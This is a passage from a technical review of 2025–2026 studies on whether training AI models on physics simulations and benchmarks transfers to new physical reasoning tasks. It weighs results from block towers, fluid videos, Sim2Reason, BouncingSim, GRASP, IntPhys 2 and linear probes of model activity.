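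Some of the head start came from knowing how to format an answer. But after 100 steps, the originally untrained model also gave only readable answers, and it still scored lower. A likely reason is that the other models had already learned to pick out the top block and measure how far off-centre it was. Both this distance and the tower's stability could be read from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity even before training, so the model may have more trouble using the information than seeing it. A good comparison would be a model trained on the same pictures to name the colour of the top block. If it learned to judge stability just as fast, the head start would come from familiarity with the pictures rather than from learning to measure the distance.

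Generalising from the two studies' failures is risky because the studies were limited. The largest model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on only one task. The 2026 pictures all showed blocks of one size from the same camera angle, so a model could do well by converting a distance on the screen into a number. The researchers also stored the models at a reduced precision of four bits per number and trained only small add-ons called adapters. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of the size they used has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 adjustable numbers, 0.8% of the layer's own 16.8 million. Training with smaller adapters produced the same lack of transfer, but the researchers didn't try training the whole model.

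### From liquids to cloth, sand and smoke

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Vision*, did train whole models, and they report more transfer. They simulated liquids being poured and stirred, varying the thickness of the liquid, the container, the background and the camera. For each scene, they used the simulator's record of speeds to make a second picture, called a Scene Dynamic Field, in which faster liquid is a deeper blue.

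The models learned to match a video to its blue picture, and to use that picture to reason step by step about what comes next. They also practised the two tasks in the final test, which were picking the next frame from four options after seeing five frames of a video, and saying whether a sequence contains a frame that doesn't belong. The test clips included both simulated videos and real ones from the web.

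Training raised GLM-4.1V's score on choosing the next frame from 25.4%, which is chance level, to 46.1%. The paper's abstract gives this gain as "20.7%", meaning percentage points. Qwen2-VL improved by 14.4 points to 41.2%. But switching on GLM-4.1V's built-in mode for reasoning before answering raised its score to 37.2% with no extra training, and the trained model's score is only about nine points higher than that.

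Li and colleagues tested transfer by giving models trained only on liquids the same two tasks with clips of cloth, sand, smoke and plasticine. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the two tasks hardly transferred. On cloth, Qwen2-VL scored 23.6% with this fine-tuning and 22.4% without it, both below chance. The models trained with blue pictures improved on all the new materials, which the researchers take as evidence that these models had learned about physical dynamics in general.

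The new materials move differently from liquids. Cloth holds together as it flutters, and smoke spreads through the air. But the questions were the same as in training, the researchers collected the clips in the same way, and the sand and plasticine clips included pouring, as the liquid ones did. Going from liquids to these materials is a much smaller step than going from a tower to a pyramid with a missing block. The tests didn't cover solid objects that collide, so they don't show whether the training would help with blocks.

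A model might also choose the next frame without physics, by picking the option most like the last frame shown. That option will often be right, whether the clip shows milk or smoke, because the researchers excluded wrong options that were close in time to the given frames or looked very similar to the right answer. They noticed this problem with consecutive frames and left gaps between frames to make the shortcut less useful. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning could have learned the shortcut too, but their training didn't transfer, which suggests that the shortcut isn't the whole explanation.

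The difference may still have come from written reasoning rather than the blue pictures. Models trained with the pictures also learned to write out their reasoning, including comparing the options one by one, while ordinary fine-tuning used only the two tasks. Given how much GLM-4.1V gained from reasoning alone, a fair test would compare these models with one trained on similar written reasoning without blue pictures.

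### Removing a wall and running the scene again

A newer study used more varied scenes and trained directly on counterfactual questions. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B write small programs that set up scenes with balls, walls, ramps and platforms. MuJoCo ran each scene, and for some questions it ran the scene again with a wall and some of the balls removed. The model then answered a multiple-choice question about a video of the original run, such as which pit a ball would have dropped into without a certain wall. It received a reward only for the exact answer, and the same reinforcement learning process improved both its scene design and its question answering.

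The researchers tested the model on three question sets from other teams. ContPhy has simulated videos of cloth, fluids, ropes and soft objects, none of which appeared in training. CausalPhys has real videos, and PhysBench covers a wide range of physical questions. The researchers also trained a simpler version that ran each scene only once and gave partial credit for close answers.

| Test | Before training (%) | Simpler version (%) | PhysEvolve (%) |
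|---|---|---|---|
| PhysBench, throwing | 46.1 | 45.9 | 54.9 |
| PhysBench, all questions | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| ContPhy, removing an object | 44.3 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| ContPhy, getting a ball into a pit | 20.0 | 25.6 | 44.4 |
| ContPhy, all questions | 37.1 | 37.4 | 39.5 |
| CausalPhys, all questions | 53.9 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

Two of the gains are too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. In the throwing category, the model got 69 questions right that it had got wrong before training, and got 33 wrong that it had previously got right. The percentages for the pit questions are consistent with a set of 90, which would mean right answers rose from 18 to 40. The gain on removing an object is less certain, because the percentages are consistent with 122 questions and only nine more right answers.

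Hu and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to work out how things change when an object is removed. But the test category with the largest gain was very similar to the training questions, one of which asks what to remove so that a ball drops into a chosen pit. The test balls may be soft where the training balls were hard, but the model had practised that kind of question. On real videos, where the scenes differ most from the training, the overall gain was 0.6 points, and the simpler version did better.

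The researchers also trained a version without the second runs. It scored 21.1% on the pit questions, about the same as before training. The researchers conclude that comparing two runs is essential for learning about causes. However, this version's training also left out questions about removing objects or reaching a goal, which may explain the low score. Training on the same questions with scrambled answers would separate the two explanations. The results also come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

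Training the simpler version showed that partial credit can reward a model for safe guesses, even when the simulator measures every error exactly. On questions about where something would end up, the model earned an average reward of 0.37 without a single exact answer in 100 rounds. On questions about starting speed, it often answered that the object wasn't moving, which was close enough to earn partial credit.

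### From two games to four others

Xu and colleagues tested whether training on some games carries over to others, which is a bigger change than a new material. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then tested it without further training on the other four games in DeepPHY: Pooltool, Kinetix, Angry Birds (launching birds at pigs) and Cut the Rope (cutting ropes to bring a sweet to a creature's mouth). These scores are for the model choosing actions without the separate model that predicts their success.

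| Game | Random play (%) | Untrained model (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 17.7 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Pooltool, 15 shots | 48.0 | 26.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 19.2 |

Angry Birds provides the best evidence of transfer, since training more than doubled the score and random play does poorly there. The percentages are consistent with a test of 34 levels, so the model went from solving about seven to 14 or more. Pooltool provides weaker evidence. The reinforcement-trained model never potted the ball with its first shot, while the untrained model did so 23.5% of the time and hardly improved on later attempts. Training may have taught the model to try something else after a failure, which would help in any game without any knowledge of physics. In Kinetix,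 which requires precise control of motors, the trained models still did worse than random play.

On these new games, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.5 to 4.4 points, which in Angry Birds is one or two levels. The gap was much larger on new puzzles from I-PHYRE, one of the training games, where reinforcement learning scored 90.0% and supervised fine-tuning 63.3%. The comparison isn't quite even, because reinforcement learning seems to have started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. As with the block towers, the choice of method mattered less for transfer than the researchers had hoped.

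The choice of training game mattered more. After reinforcement learning on I-PHYRE alone, the model scored 23.5% on Angry Birds, close to the untrained model's score. It scored 41.2% after training on PHYRE alone and 45.6% after training on both, so most of the transfer to Angry Birds came from PHYRE.

Two games are too few to show the effect of variety. *IPR-1* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained on more than 1,000 visually diverse games. A second model predicted the outcome of each action, and its predictions were used to score the first model's choices. The first model performed better as the number of training games grew, and it could also play games it hadn't seen. If that trend comes from learning physics and not from general skill at games, a model trained this way should also be better at judging whether a photographed tower will fall.

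## Does training on written questions from a simulator carry over?

A model judging a picture of a tower has to measure the blocks before it can do any physics, whereas a written question can state the masses, positions and speeds. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used MuJoCo to generate thousands of such questions, trained language models on them, and tested the models on exam problems written by people. They call the method Sim2Reason. All five models in their main results improved on problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is in physics.

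### How a scene becomes a question

Prabhudesai and colleagues build their scenes from simple bodies, such as blocks, spheres and pulleys, with adjustable properties like mass and radius. Joining bodies at random would often make no physical sense, so the researchers first combine them into sensible units, such as a block hanging from a fixed pulley, and mark where each unit can attach to others. A program then picks some units, connects them and sets the numerical values. The units cover much of school and undergraduate mechanics, plus rockets that get lighter as they burn fuel and charged particles in electric and magnetic fields.

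Each unit has template sentences, which the program strings together into a description of the scene. MuJoCo then runs the scene and records quantities such as speed, force, energy and string tension. If something happens that the description doesn't account for, such as a block hitting a pulley, the acceleration usually jumps, and the program discards the trace from that point on. It then picks an object, a quantity and a moment, and writes a question in one of three forms:

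- A numeric question asks for a value, such as the velocity of block A after 3 seconds.
- A reverse question hides one of the scene's numbers, and asks, for example, what mass block A must have if its velocity after 3 seconds is 5 m/s.
- A symbolic question replaces every number with a letter and asks for a formula.

An example from an earlier draft of *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* shows that the calculations can be too long to do at a glance. A block, a sphere and two smaller blocks joined by a spring are in a line on a smooth, level table with a wall at one end. The question is how fast the far spring block is moving after 5.44 seconds, and the simulator's answer is 0.8802 m/s. In the printed solution, the 2 kg block starts 1.5 m from the 5 kg sphere, and they approach each other at 2 m/s and 0.3 m/s, so they meet after 1.5/2.3 = 0.65 seconds.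 If they collide elastically, the block rebounds towards the wall at 1.29 m/s and the sphere moves towards the spring at 1.01 m/s, which leaves almost five seconds of motion to calculate.

The researchers trained the models on numeric questions by reinforcement learning. A model writes several solutions to each question, and the reward for each solution depends only on whether its final answer is within 5% of the simulator's value, which in this example means between about 0.84 and 0.92 m/s. The tolerance allows for simulator errors, such as when the sliding green block stopped after 0.983 m instead of 1 m. If all the solutions to a question earn the same reward, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the training replaces that question with another. Each of the Qwen2.5 models saw about 6,400 questions. Qwen3-30B, which writes much longer solutions, had half as many training steps.

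### Removing and gluing parts to find shortcuts

A question about a complicated scene can have a simple answer. Suppose a 1 kg block rests on the 30-degree slope of a 3 kg wedge, and a string pulls the wedge along a smooth floor with a force of 8 N, towards the low end of the slope. The task is to find the wedge's acceleration.

If the slope has a friction coefficient of 0.4, the block stays where it is and the two move like a single 4 kg body, so the acceleration is 8/4 = 2 m/s². A model that ignored the slope and the forces between the two objects would get this right. But if the slope is smooth, the block slides down and pushes the wedge back as it goes. With F for the pull, M and m for the masses of the wedge and the block, and θ for the slope, the acceleration is

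A = (F − mg sin θ cos θ) / (M + m sin² θ) = (8 − 4.33) / 3.25 ≈ 1.13 m/s²

Treating them as one body still gives 2 m/s², which is 77% too high and earns nothing.

Prabhudesai and colleagues wanted to train only on questions where the shortcut fails. Their program simulates altered copies of each scene, each with one unit removed or one moving joint glued rigid. If any copy gives the same answer as the original, the program drops the question. Gluing the block to the rough slope leaves the answer at 2 m/s², so the program drops that question. Gluing it to the smooth slope changes the answer from 1.13 to 2 m/s², so that question passes this check. The filter removes about 15% of questions. Here the simulator checks whether each part of a scene affects the answer, whereas ESPRIT's workers had to judge by eye whether a collision was necessary for an outcome.

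The filter seems to have a large effect. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, solved 5.7% of the Olympiad problems before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones. It's surprising that removing 15% of the questions would help so much. The researchers made this comparison on only one model, so some of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs.

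The filter could also teach a model the bad habit of looking for an effect from every object, even one that has none, because every part matters in the questions that survive. Real problems often include irrelevant details, and working out that a block won't slide also takes some physics. The dropped questions would make a good test for this habit.

### What the scores show

| Model | Physics Olympiad mechanics, before → after (%) | Textbook mechanics, before → after (%) | Simulated numeric questions, before → after (%) |
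|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 → 13.2 | 31.9 → 39.5 | 4.8 → 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 15.1 | 44.5 → 46.3 | 7.7 → 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 → 20.5 | 49.3 → 51.7 | 7.0 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 → 25.2 | 50.6 → 53.9 | 8.9 → 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 → 40.0 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 14.8 → 17.4 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues report an Olympiad gain of 5 to 10 percentage points in their abstract, and *Sim2Reason*, the paper's conference listing, repeats the figure. But their table shows gains of 4.3 to 7.5 points.

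There are only 77 Olympiad problems, so the 32B model's 5.4-point gain is about four problems. Most of the percentages are consistent with eight attempts at each problem, which would reduce the effect of luck in a model's answers but not in which problems were on the test. All five models improved, which strengthens the evidence, but they all answered the same problems. If those problems happened to suit the training, every model would have benefited.

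The results in the earlier draft are another reason for caution. The 7B model gained only 1.3 points on the Olympiad problems and lost 2.4 on the textbook problems. A 72B model, missing from the later version, gained 5.3 points on the Olympiad problems but lost 3.9 on the textbook problems. The draft describes the reward as requiring an exact answer, so the 5% tolerance may be why the 7B model later did better. Or the scores may vary a lot between training runs.

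These models were also far from the best available. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* notes that several systems now reach gold-medal level on Physics Olympiad problems.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 32B model's Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%. Prabhudesai and colleagues had trained it on 200,000 solutions that OpenAI's GPT-4, o3 and o4-mini gave to simulated questions. They suspect that this changed the model so much that it forgot general skills. However, the comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the training method, because the fine-tuned model saw far more questions and copied other models' solutions instead of finding its own.

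### Better physics or better calculation?

During training, the models read a paragraph, write a solution and either get the reward or don't. They never see anything move, although Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, describes them as learning by observation inside virtual worlds. The reward can only make successful solutions more likely, without showing the models what the law of momentum is. The models could already write some successful solutions before this training, so they had probably learned the laws from pretraining text, and the simulator gave them practice in using them.

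Some of that practice is in calculation. After training, the 32B model's score also rose from 78.4% to 82.8% on one set of mathematics problems and from 10.8% to 12.5% on another. Qwen3-30B's solutions grew longer as its accuracy improved, so it may have learned to work more thoroughly, which would help in any subject. On a set of physics problems grouped by difficulty, the 32B model gained 5.6 points at postgraduate level but only 0.5 at undergraduate level, which would be odd if it had mainly learned how blocks and pulleys behave.

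Training on mathematics alone provides a more direct comparison. Two other teams had trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, and their models scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the Olympiad problems, about the same as Sim2Reason's 25.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues write that Sim2Reason outperforms both, but they use the 40.0% score of a different model, Qwen3-30B, which had scored 35.6% before training. The 3B model reached 10.0% with mathematics problems, 13.2% with simulated questions and 10.4% with a mixture. Simulated questions may therefore have helped the small model more, but mathematics problems alone produced more than half of the same gain. It is still impressive that 6,400 automatically written questions worked as well as human-written mathematics problems.

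The form of the question also mattered. Training the 3B model on reverse questions raised its Olympiad score by only 0.2 points, and training it on symbolic questions raised it by 1.8. Reverse and symbolic questions come from the same kinds of scenes and follow the same laws as the numeric ones, so a model that was learning mechanics from the scenes should have benefited from all three. The 3B model may have gotten too few of the reverse and symbolic questions right to learn much from them.

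The printed examples include improvements in both physics and arithmetic. In one, a satellite orbiting at speed v₀ gets a sudden kick towards the Earth, and the question is how large the kick must be for the satellite to escape. The untrained model treats the two speeds as if they were in line and gets 0.41v₀, while the trained model correctly combines them at right angles and gets v₀. In a problem about a comet, the untrained model uses the right law but makes an arithmetic error by a factor of ten.

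The largest gain was on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam, where the 32B model rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. It gained less than four points on each of two other physics sets. The researchers point out that many JEEBench problems resemble the simulated scenes. Some also come with answer options, which can hide mistakes. In one such problem, a small mass moving at 5 m/s hits a bar that can turn about one end. The trained model's printed solution sets up the right equations and picks the right option, 4.30 m/s. But it also says that the bar turns at 5.0 radians per second and that 5 − 1.33 × 5.0 ≈ 4.30, when the left side is −1.65. Solving the equations correctly gives 6.98 radians per second, with the mass bouncing back at 4.30 m/s. The researchers may have shortened the solution for print, but the answer doesn't follow from the printed working, and a reward that checks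 only final answers would accept it.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, tried to reward the working as well as the final answer. They argue that models often go wrong before they calculate anything, by changing the problem without saying so. In one of their examples, a ball slides along a horizontal rail, then down a quarter circle into an electric field. A model wrote that the two ends of the rail were at different heights, which led to a negative value for a squared speed. It then set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction.

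Yang and colleagues have the model write its solution in two blocks. The first sets out the objects, conditions, equations and plan. GPT-4o-mini extracts individual claims from this block, such as which law applies to which quantities, and the system scores how well they match a reference version. The second block gives the calculation in pseudocode, which a small model translates into a working program. Automatic tests then check whether the program obeys laws such as energy conservation, whether its steps are consistent with each other, and whether its output changes as it should when an input changes. Each block determines 40% of the reward, and the final answer the other 20%.

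They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on PhysReason, a collection of exam and competition problems, and tested it on problems they had held back. It scored 30.0% before training, 32.8% after training with rewards for final answers only, and 47.9% with the full reward. On 236 harder, Olympiad-level problems from another source, it scored 15.2% with the full reward and 6.2% with rewards for final answers only, a difference of about 21 problems.

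Before reinforcement learning, the models also learned from worked solutions. In the full method, these solutions used the two-block layout. To check whether the layout explained the gain, the researchers gave the same solutions to a model but based its rewards on a language model's comparison of its answers with the reference. That model scored 32.9%. A model trained with the new reward but no worked solutions scored 37.3%, so the full gain seems to need both the new reward and the worked solutions.

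Because the training used exam problems, these results aren't evidence about simulated scenes. But Sim2Reason could also check whether a solution responds correctly to a changed input, and a simulator could provide the correct response for any change. This check is much like Sim2Reason's filter, except that it tests the model's work instead of the question.

The model also scored 56.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 46.7% with rewards for final answers only. The difference is probably three problems out of 30. Yang and colleagues think the model learned to stick to the problem as stated, a general habit that would help in both physics and mathematics.

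### Which new collision problems can a trained model solve?

Exam sets mix so many kinds of problem that it's hard to see which skills carried over. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had more control because they generated both the training and the test problems. In BouncingSim, a model has to write a program that computes where polygonal balls bouncing inside a polygonal box will be at any given time. The researchers compare the program's answers with Box2D's. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried having models write simulation code, but gave up because the code often didn't run or got the physics wrong.

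Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds: a spinning ball, a rotating box, a moving box, gravity, several boxes and several balls. The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 of 300, then quickly rose to around 70%.

| Test problems | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|
| New problems at the basic level | 70–85 |
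| Easy level: smaller boxes, more sides, faster balls | 50–75 |
| Medium level | 15–50 |
| Hard level | under 10 |
| Two kinds combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70 |
| Balls that repeat the same path forever | near 0 |

After training, the model did well on combinations it hadn't been trained on, up from scores close to zero. Sun and colleagues think this is because programs are easy to combine. A model that can write code for a moving wall and for gravity can put both in one program. By contrast, the block-tower model trained on two tasks couldn't combine them to do a third.

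But some of the combinations may have been easier than they look. Gravity is tiny at the basic level, so a program that ignored it might still pass if the tests allowed small errors. Scenes with several boxes normally have one ball, which starts in the first box, so the other boxes may not matter. Removing one feature at a time and running the scene again, as in Sim2Reason, would show how many combinations required both skills.

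The failure on repeating paths is puzzling because a correct simulation program would solve these problems without recognising the pattern, although Sun and colleagues say the problems require a new insight. Perhaps the model's programs worked only in typical scenes, or small errors may have added up, since the tests check the ball's position at regular intervals over repeated bounces.

The BouncingSim prompt also contains most of the physics, including the formula for motion under constant acceleration and the rule for how a ball rebounds from a wall. The model has to turn these into a program that finds when and where each collision happens. It therefore learned something closer to programming and geometry than to physical law.

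The study shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In a puzzle game unrelated to physics, the same model failed every problem in a set, even with 128 attempts at each, but could solve all of them after training. It needed partial credit at the start of training to begin improving, and on a harder set even partial credit didn't help.

### A physics network attached to a language model

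In *Grounded Physics Representations Enable Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, Pokora and Zhao trained a network called PhysicsFormer on about 44,400 simulated episodes, then connected it to DistilGPT-2, a small language model. PhysicsFormer turns the objects' positions, speeds and properties into a set of numbers. The language model receives these numbers, rather than a written description, along with a question.

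The combined system answered 69.2% of a set of CLEVRER questions correctly. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, which received the same information as text, scored 62.5% and 59.4%. But Pokora and Zhao had trained the connection on other CLEVRER questions, and the larger models had no such training, so the comparison doesn't test whether physics learned in one simulator transfers to a new task.

The system also hardly needed the scene. When the researchers blanked out the numbers that DistilGPT-2 received from PhysicsFormer, accuracy fell only to 65.6%. The language model then had only the wording of the question and the answer options, and it still beat every larger model, so it had evidently learned to use clues in CLEVRER's wording. The researchers explain that most of the physics had moved into the language model during training, but the model can't have learned where the objects are in a scene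 it has never seen.

Pokora and Zhao consider prediction their clearest success, with their system scoring 63.4% and GPT-4o scoring 23.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4o's much lower score probably reflects a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers read its answers. Their own system scored 55.7% even without the scene. They propose a test outside CLEVRER as the next step.

### Why might text carry over when images did not?

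Part of the contrast comes from the tests. Sim2Reason's models learned to calculate numbers in written problems and were tested on calculating the answers to other written problems, while the tower models had to answer a different kind of question or deal with photographs. The closest equivalent in Sim2Reason is the move from numeric to symbolic questions, where the gains were small. The 32B model rose from 5.6% to 10.4%, or six more correct answers if the test had 125 questions, as the percentages suggest. Qwen3-30B did slightly worse than before.

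Of the possible explanations, model size has the most evidence against it. With text, all the models from 3B to 32B improved on the Olympiad problems, and the smallest gained the most. With images, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found little transfer in their small models, and reinforcement learning on one task later produced none in a 32B model. Size alone wasn't enough, though a large model with more varied training might do better.

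The choice of reinforcement learning method doesn't explain the difference either. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues repeated part of their 2026 study with GSPO, the method Sim2Reason used, the models transferred no better than before. No one has tested whether training the whole model instead of small adapters would help.

Variety in the training data is a more promising explanation, though the evidence is thin. Sim2Reason mixes pulleys, collisions, orbits and rotating objects, while most of the tower models were trained on a single task, and even two similar tasks offer little variety. Prabhudesai and colleagues don't report what happens with fewer kinds of scene, which would be a simple test of this idea.

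Filtering out shortcuts has been tested only with text and only on the 3B model. It might matter even more for the towers in the 2026 study, where only the top block is off-centre. Removing the bottom block of a three-block tower wouldn't change whether the tower is stable, so Sim2Reason's filter would drop the question. The images also contain a visual shortcut. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to tell whether a tower is stable. Removing blocks wouldn't expose that shortcut, but varying the camera angle and the size of the blocks might.

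Nobody has tested the most obvious difference, between text and pixels, by training models on the same scenes in both forms. Researchers could do this with the towers by giving one model the pictures and another a list of the blocks' coordinates, training both to judge stability, and then asking both what would happen to a pyramid without its red block. If only the model trained on coordinates could answer, the difficulty would lie in extracting the physics from the picture. If neither could, the narrow training would be a more likely cause.

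## Can a model hold physical knowledge that its answers do not show?

When a vision-language model misjudges whether a tower is stable, it may have failed to extract the physics from the picture, or it may have extracted the physics but not used it. Both failures can produce the same wrong answer, so to tell them apart, researchers examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving a picture and writing a word. Much of this work uses a simple test in which the model only has to say whether the events in a video are physically possible.

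### Possible or impossible?

These tests are modeled on experiments that measure infants' surprise. GRASP, a set of simulated videos from 2023, has 16 kinds of scene, covering topics such as gravity, collisions and hidden objects. Each kind has 128 videos of physically possible events and 128 of impossible ones. In one kind, a dropped ball either falls to the floor or stops in mid-air. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 80%.

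Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested the vision-language models of the time on GRASP in *Pixels to Principles*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 53.7%, and no other model exceeded 54%. But InternVL 2.5, with 78 billion parameters, scored 97.7% on a scene in which an object either lands on the ground or hangs in the air. One such score raises an average over 16 scenes by three points, so a model could average 53% while guessing on the other 15. The open models also received only one frame per second. A ball dropped from a metre lands in under half a second, so its whole fall can happen between two frames.

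*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that disappear from view. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, grouped into scenes of four. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it.

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the path | Possible | Impossible |
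| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

A model that used only the ball's motion, or only whether there was an obstacle, would get two of the four right. To get all four right, it has to combine both, often after one has gone out of sight.

On the main set of 1,012 videos, people scored 96.4%, and the best text-generating model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. On a separate set whose answers the researchers keep secret, people scored 92.4% and Gemini scored 56.1%. The human scores are based on majority votes of three people. If their errors were independent, three people who were each right 89% of the time would score about 96% by majority vote.

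The models also had an advantage, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result on the main set. With random guessing, the best score from twelve runs would average 52.6%, so GPT-4o's 53.8% is very weak evidence of any ability. Gemini's score is harder to explain by luck, but it is still close to chance.

These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. Newer models have had mixed results on related tests. *Physis-Lang* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rate the physical realism of generated videos. The model's ratings agreed with people's in most cases, whereas an older automatic rater had given very different videos nearly the same score. But Peng and colleagues found substantial limits in how well vision-language models judge whether real and generated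 videos are plausible.

凤凰网's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), a news report on tests by a Beijing research institute, says Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 30 models, with 75 points out of 100. The tests use 13,262 questions from 27 public collections to measure the understanding a robot needs. The 30 models averaged 83.8 for understanding science but only 37.8 for short-term memory. Weak short-term memory would especially hurt a model on IntPhys 2, where it has to remember what was behind a screen several seconds earlier.

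### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to see whether it contains a certain quantity. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used probes in their 2026 block-tower study, on pictures in which the top block was off-centre. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect pictures with known answers. They used 600 towers, with the stability and the top block's offset known for each.
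2. Show each picture to the model and record the numbers h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on at one layer. The model itself doesn't change.
3. Find weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and a constant b, so that the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b is above zero for stable towers and below zero for unstable ones. To estimate the offset instead, choose the weights so that the score comes as close as possible to the offset itself.
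4. Test the weights on other pictures. This matters because a layer has thousands of numbers, and a probe could fit a few hundred pictures by memorising them. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues split the pictures into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after fitting the probe to the other nine.
5. Repeat for every layer.

A simple probe can compute only a limited amount by itself. Suppose one number inside the model is x, the top block's offset in block widths, negative to the left and positive to the right. If the other blocks are in line, the tower stands when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. A linear probe can't judge stability from x alone, because it has a single cut-off and the unstable towers lie on both sides of the stable ones.

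Now suppose the model represents the offset as two numbers, L for any offset to the left and R for any offset to the right. The score 0.5 − L − R is above zero exactly when the tower stands, so the linear probe works. Its success shows that the model has already turned the offset into a more useful form. A more powerful probe could compute L and R from x by itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model had done so.

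### Readable stability and poor answers

The probes for stability and offset worked on Qwen3-VL-8B even before its training on towers, when its answers about stability were much less accurate. The probes used only activity from the picture, which came before the question in the model's input, so they couldn't have picked up clues from the question's wording.

Training on the stability question brought the model's answers above 90% but hardly changed the probes' performance, so it probably taught the model to use information it already held. Stability and offset were no more readable in later layers after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, although the researchers had expected them to be.

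The researchers also warn that the shortcut in these pictures, the few pixels along the centre line, may have made the probe's task easy. Those pixels could show a block in stable towers and background in unstable ones. A probe could find that information even in a model that merely passed the picture from layer to layer. A probe trained on the raw pixels might do just as well, although an image file has no understanding of balance. The result is therefore good evidence that the model had the information it needed to answer, but it does little to show that the model had worked out anything about stability.

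### From the vision part to the language part

Ballout and colleagues used probes to find where vision-language models go wrong on GRASP. In the models they studied, a vision part turns the frames into lists of numbers, a connecting layer converts these into a form the language part can use, and the language part writes the answer. The researchers trained probes on the activity before and after the connecting layer and at the end of the language part. These probes had one hidden layer, so they weren't strictly linear.

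Probes on the vision part of the largest InternVL model distinguished possible from impossible videos with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model and 70.8% for a Qwen2.5-VL model with seven billion parameters. In all nine models, probes were more accurate on the vision part than on the end of the language part, even when the prompt described what would be possible and impossible for each kind of scene. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the vision part captures the relevant information and the language part fails to use it.

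Comparing the probe's 85% accuracy with the model's 54% isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on about 3,300 labelled GRASP videos and the model answered without any. The videos were also split at random, so the probe was trained on the same 16 kinds of scene it was tested on. It could have learned a separate rule for each kind, such as where the ball ends up when the video is possible.

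The results on IntPhys 2 fit this explanation. That benchmark has only four videos per scene, and probes on both the vision and the language parts performed at chance. A fairer comparison would train the language part's answers on the same labelled videos, which is roughly what the tower study did.

It is also unclear how much physical information the language part loses. Probes on its final layer still did better than chance, so some of the information remains there. Since that layer mainly prepares the next word, information that is hard to find there may be easy to find a few layers earlier.

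### Getting a better answer by asking differently

Researchers can reveal some knowledge without a probe by changing how they ask. GRASP also has an easier level, with basic questions such as which of four directions a ball is rolling in. Ballout and colleagues tried three ways of getting an answer from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. It was right 99.4% of the time when they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and 52.5% of the time when it wrote freely. When it described the video before answering, its accuracy fell to 41.7%, even though they again read the answer from the probabilities.

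The model evidently had the direction available at the start, but its own description then led it to a wrong answer. Anyone who tried only the last method would have concluded that the model could barely detect a ball's direction. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, at least until researchers have tried several ways of asking.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, found a similar mismatch with impossible events. In one video, dominoes fall although the ball never touches them. VideoLLaMA3, an open model, described a collision that hadn't happened, and extra training on physics questions only made its description more elaborate. Yet when the researchers showed it a single frame and asked about the positions, it correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes. So the model could detect the gap, but it described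 the video based on what usually happens when a ball rolls towards dominoes.

Zhao and colleagues tested models on 168 pairs of similar videos that need opposite answers. In some pairs, one video is impossible. In others, both are possible, but the expected event happens in only one. In the other video, for example, a hammer hits glass without breaking it. GPT-4o answered correctly for both videos in 31.0% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 32.7% and VideoLLaMA3 in 13.7%.

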